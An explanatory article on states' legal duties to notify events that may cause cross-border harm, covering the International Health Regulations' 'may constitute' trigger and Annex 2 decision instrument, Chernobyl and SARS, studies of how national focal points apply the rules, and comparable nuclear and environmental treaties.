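# The duty to notify events that may cause harm across borders, and who bears the uncertainty

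## Notification duties and why they cover events that may cause harm

A notification duty is a legal obligation on a state to tell another state, or an international body, about an event. International rules impose such duties for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents, industrial spills and works on shared rivers. They all deal with transboundary harm, which is harm in one state that comes from an event or activity in another. A government that hears early about a radioactive cloud can keep cows off the grass, and one that hears early about an infection can isolate the first travellers who carry it, but both measures lose most of their value within days.

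The trigger of a notification duty determines which events a state must notify. Some triggers require harm that has already happened, while "may" triggers require only the possibility of serious harm. The best-known "may" trigger is in the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules of the World Health Organization (WHO) on disease events that can cross borders. Article 6 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires each state to notify WHO, within 24 hours of assessing the information, of any event in its territory that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern". Only WHO's Director-General can formally declare such an emergency, known as a PHEIC.

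### The parts of a trigger

Article 6 has six working parts, and a drafter could change any of them without touching the others.

The IHR define an **event** as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, and they define disease "irrespective of origin or source". An illness without a name therefore counts as an event, and so does a chemical leak that has not yet made anyone ill.

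Article 6 of the IHR requires states to notify events that "may" constitute a PHEIC. This is a lower threshold than "is likely to" or "will", which other rules use, and the IHR attach no percentage to it. The definition of a PHEIC adds further uncertainty, since it covers an event that poses a public health *risk* to other states and could *potentially* require a coordinated response. A public health risk is in turn "a likelihood of an event that may affect adversely the health of human populations". A state must therefore report events that might meet a definition itself based largely on possibilities, so the bar is lower than a quick reading of Article 6 suggests.

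The PHEIC definition also sets how severe the harm must be. The event must be extraordinary and must endanger other states through the international spread of disease.

The duty to notify covers events in the state's own territory. If a state has evidence of a risk elsewhere, such as an infected traveller who arrives from abroad, a weaker rule requires it to inform WHO within 24 hours "as far as practicable".

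The notification clock starts at the assessment, not with the first patient or when the ministry first hears of the patient. Article 6 itself sets no limit on the assessment window, which is the time between learning of an event and deciding whether it meets the trigger.

Each state notifies WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, the office that communicates with WHO under the IHR. Neighbouring states have the most to fear, but the notification does not go to them, so they depend on what WHO passes on.

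### Chernobyl, April 1986

Two events shaped the present rules most, and other countries learned of both late. At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the crew of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine began a test on reactor No. 4. About a minute later, according to the timeline in 10 News' *Chernobyl* (2016), an explosion lifted the reactor's 1,000-ton lid and radiation escaped into the air.

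The Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, some 900 miles from Chernobyl, raised the alarm abroad on Monday 28 April. The Kyiv Post dates the first high readings there to just before 7 a.m. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, the morning shift measured rising radioactivity on staff who passed the station's portal monitor. A check of the ground outside also gave raised values, and the station evacuated part of its site. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the first reports reached the institute at around 10 a.m. and its task force met at 10:30.

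The Swedes did not know where the material came from, so they searched at home. Managers at the nuclear company Studsvik suspected one of their own laboratories, according to a participant quoted in a chronology by WISE, an anti-nuclear information service. Staff at Forsmark went inside the station's chimney to check it. It took until about 15:30 to rule out Forsmark, and by then the radiation institute had concluded that the fallout came from somewhere to the east. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Sweden informed its scientific attaché in Moscow and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body.

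The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, met in Moscow on the same day. The record, translated by the National Security Archive, lists decisions to continue the emergency work, to house and employ the evacuated citizens, to "prepare and publish an announcement for the press", and to report back on the investigation. None of these decisions concerned a message to other governments. According to the WISE chronology, Radio Moscow broadcast a statement by the state news agency TASS at 20:00. The statement, as printed by UPI (1986), said that an accident had damaged one reactor, measures were under way, the victims were receiving aid, and there was now a government commission. It did not give the time of the accident, the size of the release or the direction of the cloud. A White House spokesman said that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

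More than 66 hours had passed since the explosion. The Politburo record mentions people whom the authorities had already moved out of the area, so someone had judged the release dangerous at home well before the public heard of it. Moscow could still call it uncertain whether the wind would carry harmful amounts across a border. Under a rule that required proof of harm abroad, the Soviet Union would have had no duty to notify other states until Swedish instruments supplied that proof. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which, according to the IAEA's summary, covers an accident that "has resulted or may result" in a release across borders.

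### SARS and the closed list

Disease law already had a notification duty, and an old one. Its defect was its scope. NamibLII, a Namibian legal database, reproduces the 1969 version of the IHR as the schedule to a South African act of 1974. Set against Article 6 of the 2005 version, the old Article 3 looks like this:

| Part of the trigger | 1969 regulations | 2005 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Event | First case of cholera, plague, smallpox or yellow fever | Any manifestation of disease, or occurrence with a potential for it |
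| Probability | "Reasonably certain clinical diagnosis" | "May constitute" |
| Severity | Not stated; a place on the list stood in for it | A public health emergency of international concern |
| Place | Own territory, with a separate rule for imported cases | Own territory, with a separate rule for risks found elsewhere |
| Clock | 24 hours from being informed of the case | 24 hours from assessment |
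| Recipient | WHO | WHO |

The 1969 list was easy to apply. A health ministry with a cholera patient did not have to judge whether to notify, so the deadline could run from the moment it heard of the case. On that point the 1969 rule was stricter than its replacement. But the list could not include a disease that nobody had yet described, and after smallpox was eradicated it had shrunk to three diseases.

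Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was such a disease. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the Chinese province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the first official report to WHO to 11 February 2003, 87 days later. That report listed 305 cases and 5 deaths. A chapter on China in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) reports that the health ministry informed WHO around 7 February. On 21 February an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and passed the virus to at least 12 guests and visitors, some of whom took it to Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. On 2 April WHO's team received permission to enter Guangdong. By 17 May WHO had counted 7,761 probable cases and 623 deaths.

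The law professor David Fidler wrote in *SARS and International Law*, a short paper published by the American Society of International Law in April 2003, that China had broken no rule on notification. The 1969 International Health Regulations (IHR) required it to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and no other international obligation required it to report anything else. Fidler wrote that China's reluctance to report SARS may have made the epidemic worse but did not make China legally responsible. The IHR also limited WHO, which could investigate an outbreak only if the disease was on the list and the government consented.

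A wider duty might still not have produced an early report. The Institute of Medicine chapter describes several other causes of the silence. Chinese rules classified any outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. An expert report of 27 January was marked "top secret" and went unopened for three days because no official with the right clearance was available. Provincial leaders worried about the economy, and Beijing's authorities did not want to disturb the National People's Congress in March. Atypical pneumonia was also missing from the list of diseases in China's domestic law. The experts had not grasped the danger either; their report did not mention that the illness seemed contagious. A duty to notify events that may cause harm would have removed the legal excuse but left most of these obstacles in place.

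The better argument for the wider trigger comes from the 2003 SARS outbreak, when WHO acted without waiting for proof. It issued an emergency travel advisory on 15 March, and the first of its five stated reasons was that the cause was unknown. Laboratories identified the virus only in mid-April, so a rule that required a named agent would have delayed the advisory by another month. WHO reports that after the advisory every country with imported cases, apart from provinces in China, either prevented further spread or kept it very low. This is WHO's judgement of its own alert, written while the epidemic was still running and with no comparison group. WHO also suggests that emergency planning after the 2001 anthrax letters may explain the mild course in countries such as the United States. Still, many hospital staff told WHO that the alert was one reason they caught cases quickly.

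Work on revising the IHR had begun in the mid-1990s, before SARS, but the outbreak showed governments what the old list left out. The World Health Assembly adopted the new text on 23 May 2005. States now assess each event using a set of questions in Annex 2. That annex still names certain diseases, but the duty to notify also covers other events. Under Article 7, a state with evidence of an "unexpected or unusual" event which may constitute a PHEIC must also give WHO all relevant information, whatever the event's origin. The 2024 amendments, in force for most states since 19 September 2025, did not change the "may constitute" wording.

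### Notifying and declaring

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the state decides whether an event *may* be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and the WHO Director-General decides whether it *is* one. Notifying an event therefore does not amount to announcing an emergency, which makes a broad duty to notify more workable.

Article 12 gives the second decision to the Director-General, who weighs the state's information, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence, the risk of international spread and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. After provisionally concluding that there is a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the affected state. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the matter goes through the committee's procedure. The state cannot veto the result or declare a PHEIC itself.

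Under Article 11, WHO may use a notification to verify and assess the event, but it generally does not make the information available to all other states until certain conditions hold, such as a declared PHEIC or confirmed international spread. A state that notifies therefore commits itself to very little, admitting only that it cannot rule out a PHEIC.

### Who carries the uncertainty

Somebody has to act on incomplete facts between the first odd report and the final answer. The burden of uncertainty consists of three questions: who must investigate, who must supply proof, and who bears the loss if the guess is wrong. An invented case shows how each is settled under the IHR.

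Suppose a hospital in state A, a few kilometres from the border with state B, admits eleven patients with severe pneumonia in two weeks. Tests for influenza and the common bacteria are negative. Two of the patients are nurses, which might mean that the illness spreads from person to person or might be a coincidence. The hospital's report reaches the ministry in A's capital on a Monday.

State A, where the event occurs, must assess it under Article 6 and have the capacity to do so under Article 5. State B has no right to send a team across the border. WHO must offer to help A, but A may refuse. If A has too little information to work through the Annex 2 questions, Article 8 of the 2005 text says it "may" keep WHO advised and consult it. The 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should", but eleven states, including the United States, have rejected those amendments. After the Chernobyl accident,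 the wrong state had to investigate, and Swedish engineers spent a working day inspecting their own plants for a leak that was in Ukraine.

Nobody has to prove harm at the first stage. State A cannot delay notification until a laboratory has identified the microbe, because an unexplained cluster can meet a "may" trigger. Evidence matters more at the second stage, when the Director-General decides on a PHEIC. But the IHR do not require A to prove that the cluster is harmless before deciding not to notify. If A's officials wrongly conclude that the cluster is minor, that conclusion stands until WHO hears otherwise, perhaps from a local newspaper or a sick traveller in B. WHO must then ask A for verification, and A must provide a first reply and the available facts within 24 hours.

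Who bears the loss depends on which mistake A makes. If A notifies and the laboratory finds a familiar bacterium in the hospital's water pipes ten days later, the notification was a false alarm, meaning that the notified event turned out not to be serious. A has paid for the tests and, if the news got out, has lost visitors and export orders. Articles 6 to 12 do not oblige anyone to compensate A for these losses. If A stays silent and the illness spreads, the result is a missed warning, a serious event that a state notified late or not at all, which harms patients in B as well as in A.

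WHO argued after SARS that a state that conceals an outbreak also hurts itself, because it loses credibility and the outbreak may spiral out of control at home. That is probably true over a year. But when officials must decide whether a cluster of cases "may" be an emergency, the harm from reporting it is near and easy to picture, while the harm from silence is only possible and would fall partly on foreigners. Those officials also work for the government that would bear the loss from a false alarm.

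## How the International Health Regulations decide what "may constitute" an emergency

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations requires officials to notify events that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) "in accordance with the decision instrument". That instrument, Annex 2, is a one-page flowchart followed by two pages of questions and examples. An event counts as one that "may" constitute a PHEIC if the disease is on a short list, or if the assessor answers "yes" to at least two of four questions.

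### Before the flowchart

Officials can apply Annex 2 only to events that reach the national level. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes Annex 1, which describes how events get there. Local health workers must be able to detect illness or death above the expected level. An intermediate office, such as a province, passes "urgent" events to the national level, which has 48 hours to assess them. Under Annex 1, an event is urgent if it has a serious impact, or if it is unusual or unexpected and has high potential for spread. Three of the four questions in Annex 2 use almost the same words, so a provincial official has already roughly answered them by the time the National IHR Focal Point receives the report.

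Those rough answers may rest on other criteria. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* (Armstrong, McNabb and colleagues, 2010) reports a 2009 survey of how US state epidemiologists decided whether to tell the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention about an unusual event. Of 51 jurisdictions, 47 answered. A quarter reported using WHO's algorithm, and slightly more reported using their state's own algorithm. The rest used something else or were not sure what their state used.

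A first notification need not be complete. Under Article 6(2), a state that has notified must keep sending what it learns, including laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. Officials usually lack these facts on the first day.

### Two lists and a catch-all

The flowchart opens with three boxes. The first lists four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. A single case that fits WHO's definition requires notification, and the assessor skips the flowchart's four questions. This is because the drafters answered the first two in advance, by describing such a case in the box as "unusual or unexpected" and as something that may have serious public health impact.

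The second box lists diseases that an assessor must always assess with the questions: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg, West Nile fever, and others of special national or regional concern, such as dengue. Cholera, plague and yellow fever were the last three diseases on the old closed list. The 2005 text is looser about these three than the 1969 text, because a health ministry that sees cholera every rainy season can now conclude that another case is neither unusual nor serious and leave it unreported.

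Although Ebola is one of the most feared diseases, it is in the second box, so an official has to answer the questions for an Ebola case. Two of the answers will nearly always be "yes". According to the UK government's *High consequence infectious disease* guidance, WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 May 2026 over Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

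The third box covers any other event "of potential international public health concern", including events of unknown cause. These must also go through the questions.

### The four questions

| Question | Grounds for a "yes" | Words that leave room |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the public health impact serious? | Many cases or deaths for that place and time; a potential for high impact; a need for outside help | "large", "potential", "high" |
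| 2. Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Unknown agent, source or route; a course worse than expected; the return of an eliminated disease | "unusual", "more severe than expected" |
| 3. Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A link to similar events abroad; any factor that points to movement across a border | "significant", "any factor", "potential" |
| 4. Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Past restrictions over similar events; suspect exports; a large gathering or tourist area; enquiries from foreign officials or media | "significant", "similar", "suspected" |

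These four questions have eleven smaller questions under them, and a "yes" to any smaller question makes the answer to the main question above it "yes". The annex also gives examples, such as cases among health staff, as non-binding guidance. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007), in *Global Public Health Security*, acknowledged that each question requires some judgment and described the examples as an aid to that judgment.

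Article 6 covers events that "may" constitute an emergency. Question 3 in the annex refers to a "significant risk" of spread, but one of the smaller questions under it requires only "any factor that should alert us to the potential" for movement across a border. There are two natural ways to read this. An assessor who starts from the smaller question can answer "yes" to a significant risk on only a hint that spread is possible. An assessor who starts from the main question will want to know how large a risk must be to count as significant, but the annex does not define the word.

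Under Question 2, a state's uncertainty about an event counts towards notifying it. The annex's first example of an unusual event is one with an unknown agent, source or route of transmission. A state that cannot tell what it is dealing with therefore already has one "yes" and must notify if it answers "yes" to one more question. Under the 1969 rules, it would not have had to notify WHO of an illness it could not identify.

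A state can notify an event without answering "yes" on international spread, because "yes" to questions 1 and 2 is enough. The definition of a PHEIC, however, requires a risk to other states through the spread of disease. The state can therefore leave WHO to judge whether that risk exists. This is slightly limited by the third box, which admits only events of potential international concern, so an assessor can exclude a purely local accident before reaching question 1.

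Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen patterns of answers, and eleven of them contain at least two "yes" answers, which is enough to require notification. The rule therefore favours notifying, and it also magnifies differences between assessors. Suppose a strict assessor has a 30 per cent chance of saying "yes" to each question about a borderline event, and a lenient one has a 70 per cent chance. If the four answers were independent, the strict assessor would notify about 35 per cent of the time and the lenient one about 92 per cent. Real answers are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how a moderate difference on each question can produce a large difference in the result.

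### The same outbreak, twice

The border hospital from the previous section, which had eleven patients with unexplained pneumonia in two weeks, two of them nurses, is a fair test case. This section adds that nobody has died and that one patient drives a delivery van into state B twice a week. Two assessors in state A's ministry receive the same file.

| Question | Cautious assessor | Relaxed assessor |
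|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious? | Yes. Cases among health staff are one of the annex's own examples. | No. Eleven cases and no deaths is an ordinary bad fortnight. |
| 2. Unusual? | Yes. The agent is unknown. | Yes, for now. |
| 3. Significant risk of spread? | Yes. The illness is passing between people and the driver crosses the border. | No. Nothing proves that it passes between people, so the driver's trips are beside the point. |
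| 4. Significant risk of restrictions? | Yes. SARS began like this and led to them. | No. Nobody abroad has asked. |
| Result | Notify within 24 hours | Do not notify at this stage |

The two agree on every fact in the file. They differ mainly on whether the nurses caught the illness from their patients. That judgement decides question 1, because infection among staff suggests a contagious agent, and question 3, because the annex's example about travel applies "where there is evidence of local spread". The rule requires only two yes answers, so this one uncertain judgement can determine whether notification is required.

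The cautious assessor's reading fits the text better. The second of the smaller questions asks about the *potential* for high impact, and a cluster of unexplained pneumonia among patients and staff clearly has it. The relaxed assessor has read "potential" as "shown". But the examples are not binding, and nobody outside the ministry reviews the answers at this point, so the relaxed reading stands. The result is provisional, because the flowchart ends with an instruction to reassess when more information becomes available, but it sets no date for doing so. A third sick nurse would probably change the relaxed assessor's answer, but time would have been lost by then.

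### Two rules for thin evidence

Article 7, on "unexpected or unusual" events, keeps the "may constitute" condition and applies Article 6 in full, so it does not lower the bar. It adds a duty to send *all* relevant information. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, treated Article 7 as part of the explanation of Article 6, so that the events a state must notify include unexpected or unusual ones of any origin. The words about origin matter most when the origin is embarrassing, because a government that suspects a deliberate release or a leak from one of its own laboratories cannot use that suspicion as a reason to withhold notification.

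Article 7 would not change the relaxed assessor's answer. He agrees that the cluster is unusual, but he counts only one "yes", so he concludes that it does not meet the "may constitute" test.

The flowchart allows only "yes" or "no" answers, so a state that doesn't know the answer can consult WHO under Article 8. It can also ask WHO to help assess the evidence, and WHO must treat the information as confidentially as it would a notification. This gives a ministry that fears overreacting an easy middle course between notifying WHO and saying nothing.

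The weakness of consultation with WHO is that it is optional. The state itself decides whether its information is insufficient. An assessor with little information can answer "don't know" and consult WHO, or answer "no" and take no further action, and neither choice breaches a duty. WHO can ask the state for verification, but this helps only if a rumour of the event reaches WHO from another source.

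### What the 2024 amendments changed

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body of member states, adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024. They changed the trigger for notification only modestly. Article 7, the four questions, the rule of two and the list of diseases that states always notify are unchanged.

The amendments changed the third box of Annex 2 to single out, among events of unknown cause, "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause". SARS and COVID-19 both first appeared this way. Such clusters already had to go through the questions as events of unknown cause, so the change mainly removes an excuse for skipping the questions. The new words do not move these clusters into the first box, where a single case requires notification. In the example above, the relaxed assessor must now go through the questions for the eleven patients,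 but he can still answer "yes" to only one.

Under Article 8, states now "should" consult WHO, where previously they "may", and they are asked to do so in a timely manner. This makes it harder to defend a state that did not consult, but it does not create a duty, as the "shall" in Article 6 does. The change to Article 6 concerns what happens after notification. WHO previously had to pass on notifications that fell within the competence of the IAEA, and it must now do the same for other intergovernmental organisations.

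The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that also involves wide geographical spread, health systems beyond their capacity, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid and coordinated international action. All four conditions must be met, but for the first three a high risk is enough. The Director-General decides whether an event is a pandemic emergency, and a notifying state does not have to consider the question. The same resolution, the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment approach for determining emergencies, which also concerns the Director-General's decision and not the state's. No one was asked to define "significant risk" for the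 officials who decide whether to notify.

Eleven of the 196 parties to the IHR rejected the amendments and remain bound by earlier versions. They can withdraw their rejection at any time, according to a WHO release carried in September 2025 by New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. Four parties, which may overlap with the eleven, had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the period before changes take effect. For them the new text was due to take effect on 19 September 2026, a year later than for most, unless they rejected it by 19 March of that year, so the count of eleven may since have changed. States outside the amendments have the same four questions and the same duty under Articles 6 and 7, so an outbreak there meets the trigger on practically the same terms. Under Article 8, however, these states still only "may" consult.

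### Ten invented events

Real focal points differ in much the same way as the two made-up assessors above. For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues invited 193 focal points to judge ten short descriptions of fictitious events. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 (74 per cent) replied. For each event, they answered the four questions, gave their personal opinion and said whether the IHR required notification. They could also answer "don't know". Seven public health experts judged the same events, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them supported it.

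The experts thought five events required notification: pneumonia with deaths among health workers, arsenic in drinking water, failing HIV drugs, a case of wild polio, and a mould toxin in wheat. Between 76 and 91 per cent of focal points favoured notifying each one, and the typical focal point identified four of the five.

The experts saw no duty to notify four further events, including a local outbreak of *Klebsiella* bacteria resistant to all antibiotics, a moderate rise in dengue, and blast and burn injuries from an accident. The focal points split almost evenly on each of the four, with 54 to 60 per cent on the larger side. The typical focal point agreed with the experts on two of them. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, but 78 per cent of focal points would have notified it.

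On dengue, respondents disagreed about how large an increase has to be before it is serious, and the annex sets no threshold. They agreed that the *Klebsiella* event was serious but disagreed about whether it was unexpected. Resistance has been rising for years, so the event was in one sense expected, but bacteria that no drug can treat were still rare. Foot-and-mouth disease hardly ever infects people, and the annex is unclear about animal diseases. On the accident, focal points agreed that there was no risk of international spread or restrictions. That left questions 1 and 2, and an explosion can easily look both serious and unexpected, which is enough under a rule that doesn't require a cross-border element.

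Question 3, on the risk of international spread, produced the most disagreement. Excluding the polio case, which needed no questions, the survey had 36 combinations of event and question. On ten of these, the most popular answer drew less than 60 per cent of respondents, and five of the ten concerned question 3. One of the five was the pneumonia among health workers, the event most like SARS. Haustein and colleagues attributed that split to the annex's examples, which emphasize circumstances such as a patient's recent travel more than how contagious the agent might be. A reader who follows the examples closely may count only an imminent risk as significant. The experts did only somewhat better, with no clear majority on nine of the 36 combinations.

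Nearly two thirds of focal points also departed at least once from the rule that two "yes" answers require notification, and these departures made up 15 per cent of all assessments. Respondents found two or more criteria fulfilled in 71 per cent of cases but considered only 66 per cent notifiable. If they had followed the rule strictly, the typical focal point would have agreed with the experts on only one of the four events that needed no notification, and agreement on the other five events would not have improved significantly. By the experts' standard, the departures therefore improved some assessments.

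Some of the disagreement between focal points and experts may come from lack of practice. In the previous twelve months, 18 per cent of respondents had not used Annex 2, and another 51 per cent had used it less than once a month. Frequency of use and national income together explained only 15 per cent of the variation in how closely focal points matched the experts.

WHO funded the survey and two of its authors worked there, but this does not obviously bias a result that is partly unflattering. The design has more important limits. Notifying an invented event has no consequences, and respondents may have found it more respectable to over-report on paper. Each description was short and fixed, whereas a real outbreak changes daily and an assessor must return to it. The survey also could not reach the other officials or politicians who may make the actual decision. The rates of success and error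 are based on very few events, five and four.

### A hundred and seventy-five real ones

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used a larger sample and a different standard. They took 175 outbreaks from a published list of emerging diseases covering 1940 to 2004, working backwards from the most recent. One investigator applied Annex 2 to each, using only what was known at the time of the outbreak. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

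| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2: notify | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Annex 2: do not notify | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The instrument's *sensitivity*, the share of important events that it catches, was 44 out of 46, or about 96 per cent. Its *specificity*, the share of unimportant events that it leaves out, was 49 out of 129, or 38 per cent. Of the 124 events that the investigator would have notified, 44 were important, so nearly two in three would have been false alarms.

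That last figure depends heavily on which events officials assess with the instrument. In this sample, 26 per cent of events were of international concern. If a ministry ran every odd report through the questions and only 5 per cent were of international concern, about one notification in thirteen would be a true warning, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity. In practice provincial and national officials discard obviously trivial reports first, which raises the share of true warnings. Edelstein and colleagues considered the low specificity acceptable while states notify few events, because missing an important event does more harm than checking an unimportant one. As an indication of how few, WHO had posted 24 US reports on its secure website by December 2011, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half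 of them concerned influenza, and the others included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner), Lassa fever and an oil spill.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' hindsight half the time on seriousness, 58 per cent of the time on unusualness, 81 per cent on international spread and 96 per cent on restrictions. The result on spread is compatible with the Geneva survey, where spread was the question that divided people most, because the survey measured whether many officials agreed with one another, while the later study measured whether one careful person's forecasts came true. Restrictions are uncommon, so a forecaster who usually answers "no" on that question will usually be right.

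The 96 per cent figure also calls for some caution. It comes from a single reader who followed the rule of two to the letter, which most focal points did not. The reader could also recognise famous outbreaks from the file, such as the first appearance of Nipah virus, and knew how they had ended. The experts judged "international concern" by the same four criteria put in the past tense, so the study tests whether Annex 2 predicts its own categories, not whether they are the right ones. All 175 events in the sample were infectious disease events that somebody had noticed and published, and 54 were cases of drug resistance. The sample therefore excluded chemical and nuclear events, as well as outbreaks that no doctor recognised.

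### How focal points use the instrument

On paper, Annex 2 catches nearly all important events and many others. If officials applied it that way, WHO would hear of most serious events from the states concerned. But Haustein and colleagues quote a WHO audit from the time of the Geneva survey, which found that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information".

WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* page describes a study by a University of Ottawa team, which interviewed 29 focal points and then surveyed 133, between October 2009 and February 2010. In the survey, 77 per cent reported that they always or usually used the annex to assess potential emergencies, and 95 per cent found it always or usually useful. Although the treaty covers all hazards, only 45 per cent considered the annex fully relevant to chemical contamination and 27 per cent to communicable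 diseases in animals, compared with 88 per cent for smallpox. Nearly all the offices received surveillance data from health agencies, but only a third received it from environment agencies and 6 per cent from energy agencies, and the annex has little effect on hazards that focal points never hear about. Half of the respondents also wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, which would have settled the dengue question above.

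According to WHO's summary, the researchers in these early studies concluded that the barriers to notification probably lie within countries, in weak surveillance, poor flow of information and political worries, and not in Annex 2. That conclusion fits the evidence from the hypothetical cases, but it gives slightly too little weight to the wording. The Ottawa team suggested that the criteria, which the drafters kept vague so that states would report more, may also give a reluctant official room to report less. The relaxed assessor above reported less without breaking a rule. None of these studies can distinguish between the two explanations, because none compared the present wording with a tighter or looser one on real events.

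A later survey, from the end of 2019, comes closest to recording real decisions. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) received answers from 121 of 196 focal points. Thirteen per cent had never notified WHO of a potential PHEIC. Of those that had, 76 per cent based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5 per cent of respondents recalled ever deciding not to notify a potential emergency. One explained that the outbreak was local, another that the office had applied Annex 2 late, and a third wrote "maybe fear of its impact". The 5 per cent surely understates missed warnings, because it counts only decisions that a focal point made, remembered and was willing to report. Events that a provincial office had judged not urgent would never have reached the focal point.

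## How likely harm must be under other treaties and in court

The IHR include a flowchart to help officials apply the word "may". Most other notification duties give officials only the treaty's wording, which varies. In the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of certain incidents involving nuclear weapons. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted at the IAEA in 1986, covers accidents at reactors and other nuclear sites. The Espoo Convention of 1991, which the United Nations' economic commission for Europe (UNECE) reprinted with its amendments as *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), covers planned projects such as refineries and motorways. The *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), or Watercourses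 Convention, covers shared rivers and lakes.

| Treaty | Event | Words for probability | Words for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident Measures Agreement | Unexplained or accidental incident with a nuclear weapon | "possible" detonation that "could create a risk" | Outbreak of nuclear war |
| Early Notification Convention | Accident at a listed nuclear facility or activity | Release "occurs or is likely to occur" and "has resulted or may result" in a release across a border | "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state |
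| Espoo Convention | Planned project on a list | "likely" | "significant adverse transboundary impact" |
| Watercourses Convention, plans | Planned works on a shared river | "may have" | "significant adverse effect" |
| Watercourses Convention, emergencies | Sudden natural or man-made event | "causes, or poses an imminent threat of causing" | "serious harm" |

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear accidents

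The 1971 agreement combines the lowest probability wording in the table with the gravest harm. Article 2 covers accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incidents in which a nuclear detonation need only be possible and need only be able to create a risk of war. Article 3 applies a similar test to unidentified objects on missile warning systems and to signs of interference with those systems, so each side has to report before it can explain what it has seen. The two governments could accept such a low threshold because few incidents can start a nuclear war and an unnecessary message does little harm by comparison. For other unexplained nuclear incidents, Article 5 lets each side decide whether to inform the other.

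Under the 1986 convention, a state must notify only if a release "occurs or is likely to occur" and the accident "has resulted or may result" in a release across a border. The second phrase is better known, but the first sets the higher threshold. Suppose engineers at a damaged plant put the chance of a release at 20 per cent, and the wind would carry any release straight into a neighbouring country. On an ordinary reading, a release is possible but not yet likely, so the state has no duty to notify, though Article 3 allows it to do so voluntarily.

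Once all the tests are met, the state must notify "forthwith" the states that are or may be physically affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must also give the "assumed or established cause" as far as it knows it, so it cannot delay notification until it has found the cause. The convention does not define "radiological safety significance" or set a dose or quantity for it.

### Ruthenium over Europe, 2017

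In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear reactors. No state had reported an accident. In November the French radiation institute IRSN used the measurements and weather data to estimate that 100 to 300 terabecquerels had been released between the Volga and the Urals in the last week of September. In 2019 Olivier Masson and a large group of European researchers concluded in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* that the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals was the likely source. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied any accident at its plants, and Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere.

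If the release did come from Mayak, two of the tests are easily met, because there was a release and it crossed borders. Whether it could be of "radiological safety significance for another State" is open to argument. IRSN found that the concentrations in Europe were too low to affect health, and Russia could have relied on that. But officials have to apply the word "could" on the day of the accident, when they may know roughly how much has escaped but not what instruments abroad will record. IRSN also judged that a release of this size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. Such a release could plainly matter to a neighbouring state if the wind changed or rain brought the material down there, so the better reading is that the duty applied.

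That argument never took place, because Russia disputed the facts rather than the threshold. The 1986 convention gives no one the power to inspect a suspected plant or to decide that a release has happened. A state can ask for consultations and, after a year, take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but Article 11 lets states opt out of both when they join. The ruthenium case is therefore weak evidence about whether the threshold is too high or too low. It does show that a "may" trigger has little force if only the notifying state can establish that the event occurred.

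### Planned projects and shared rivers

Espoo sets a higher bar for planned projects than the rules for accidents do, even though officials have much more time to consider a project. According to UNECE's public booklet *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention*, countries normally apply the convention when a project is on its list and is also likely to have a significant adverse impact across a border. The list has 22 entries, many with a minimum size, such as 200 tonnes a day for pulp and paper mills, 2,100 metres for airport runways, or 85,000 birds for broiler chicken farms. States can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were on the list, and an appendix suggests that they consider the project's size, location and effects.

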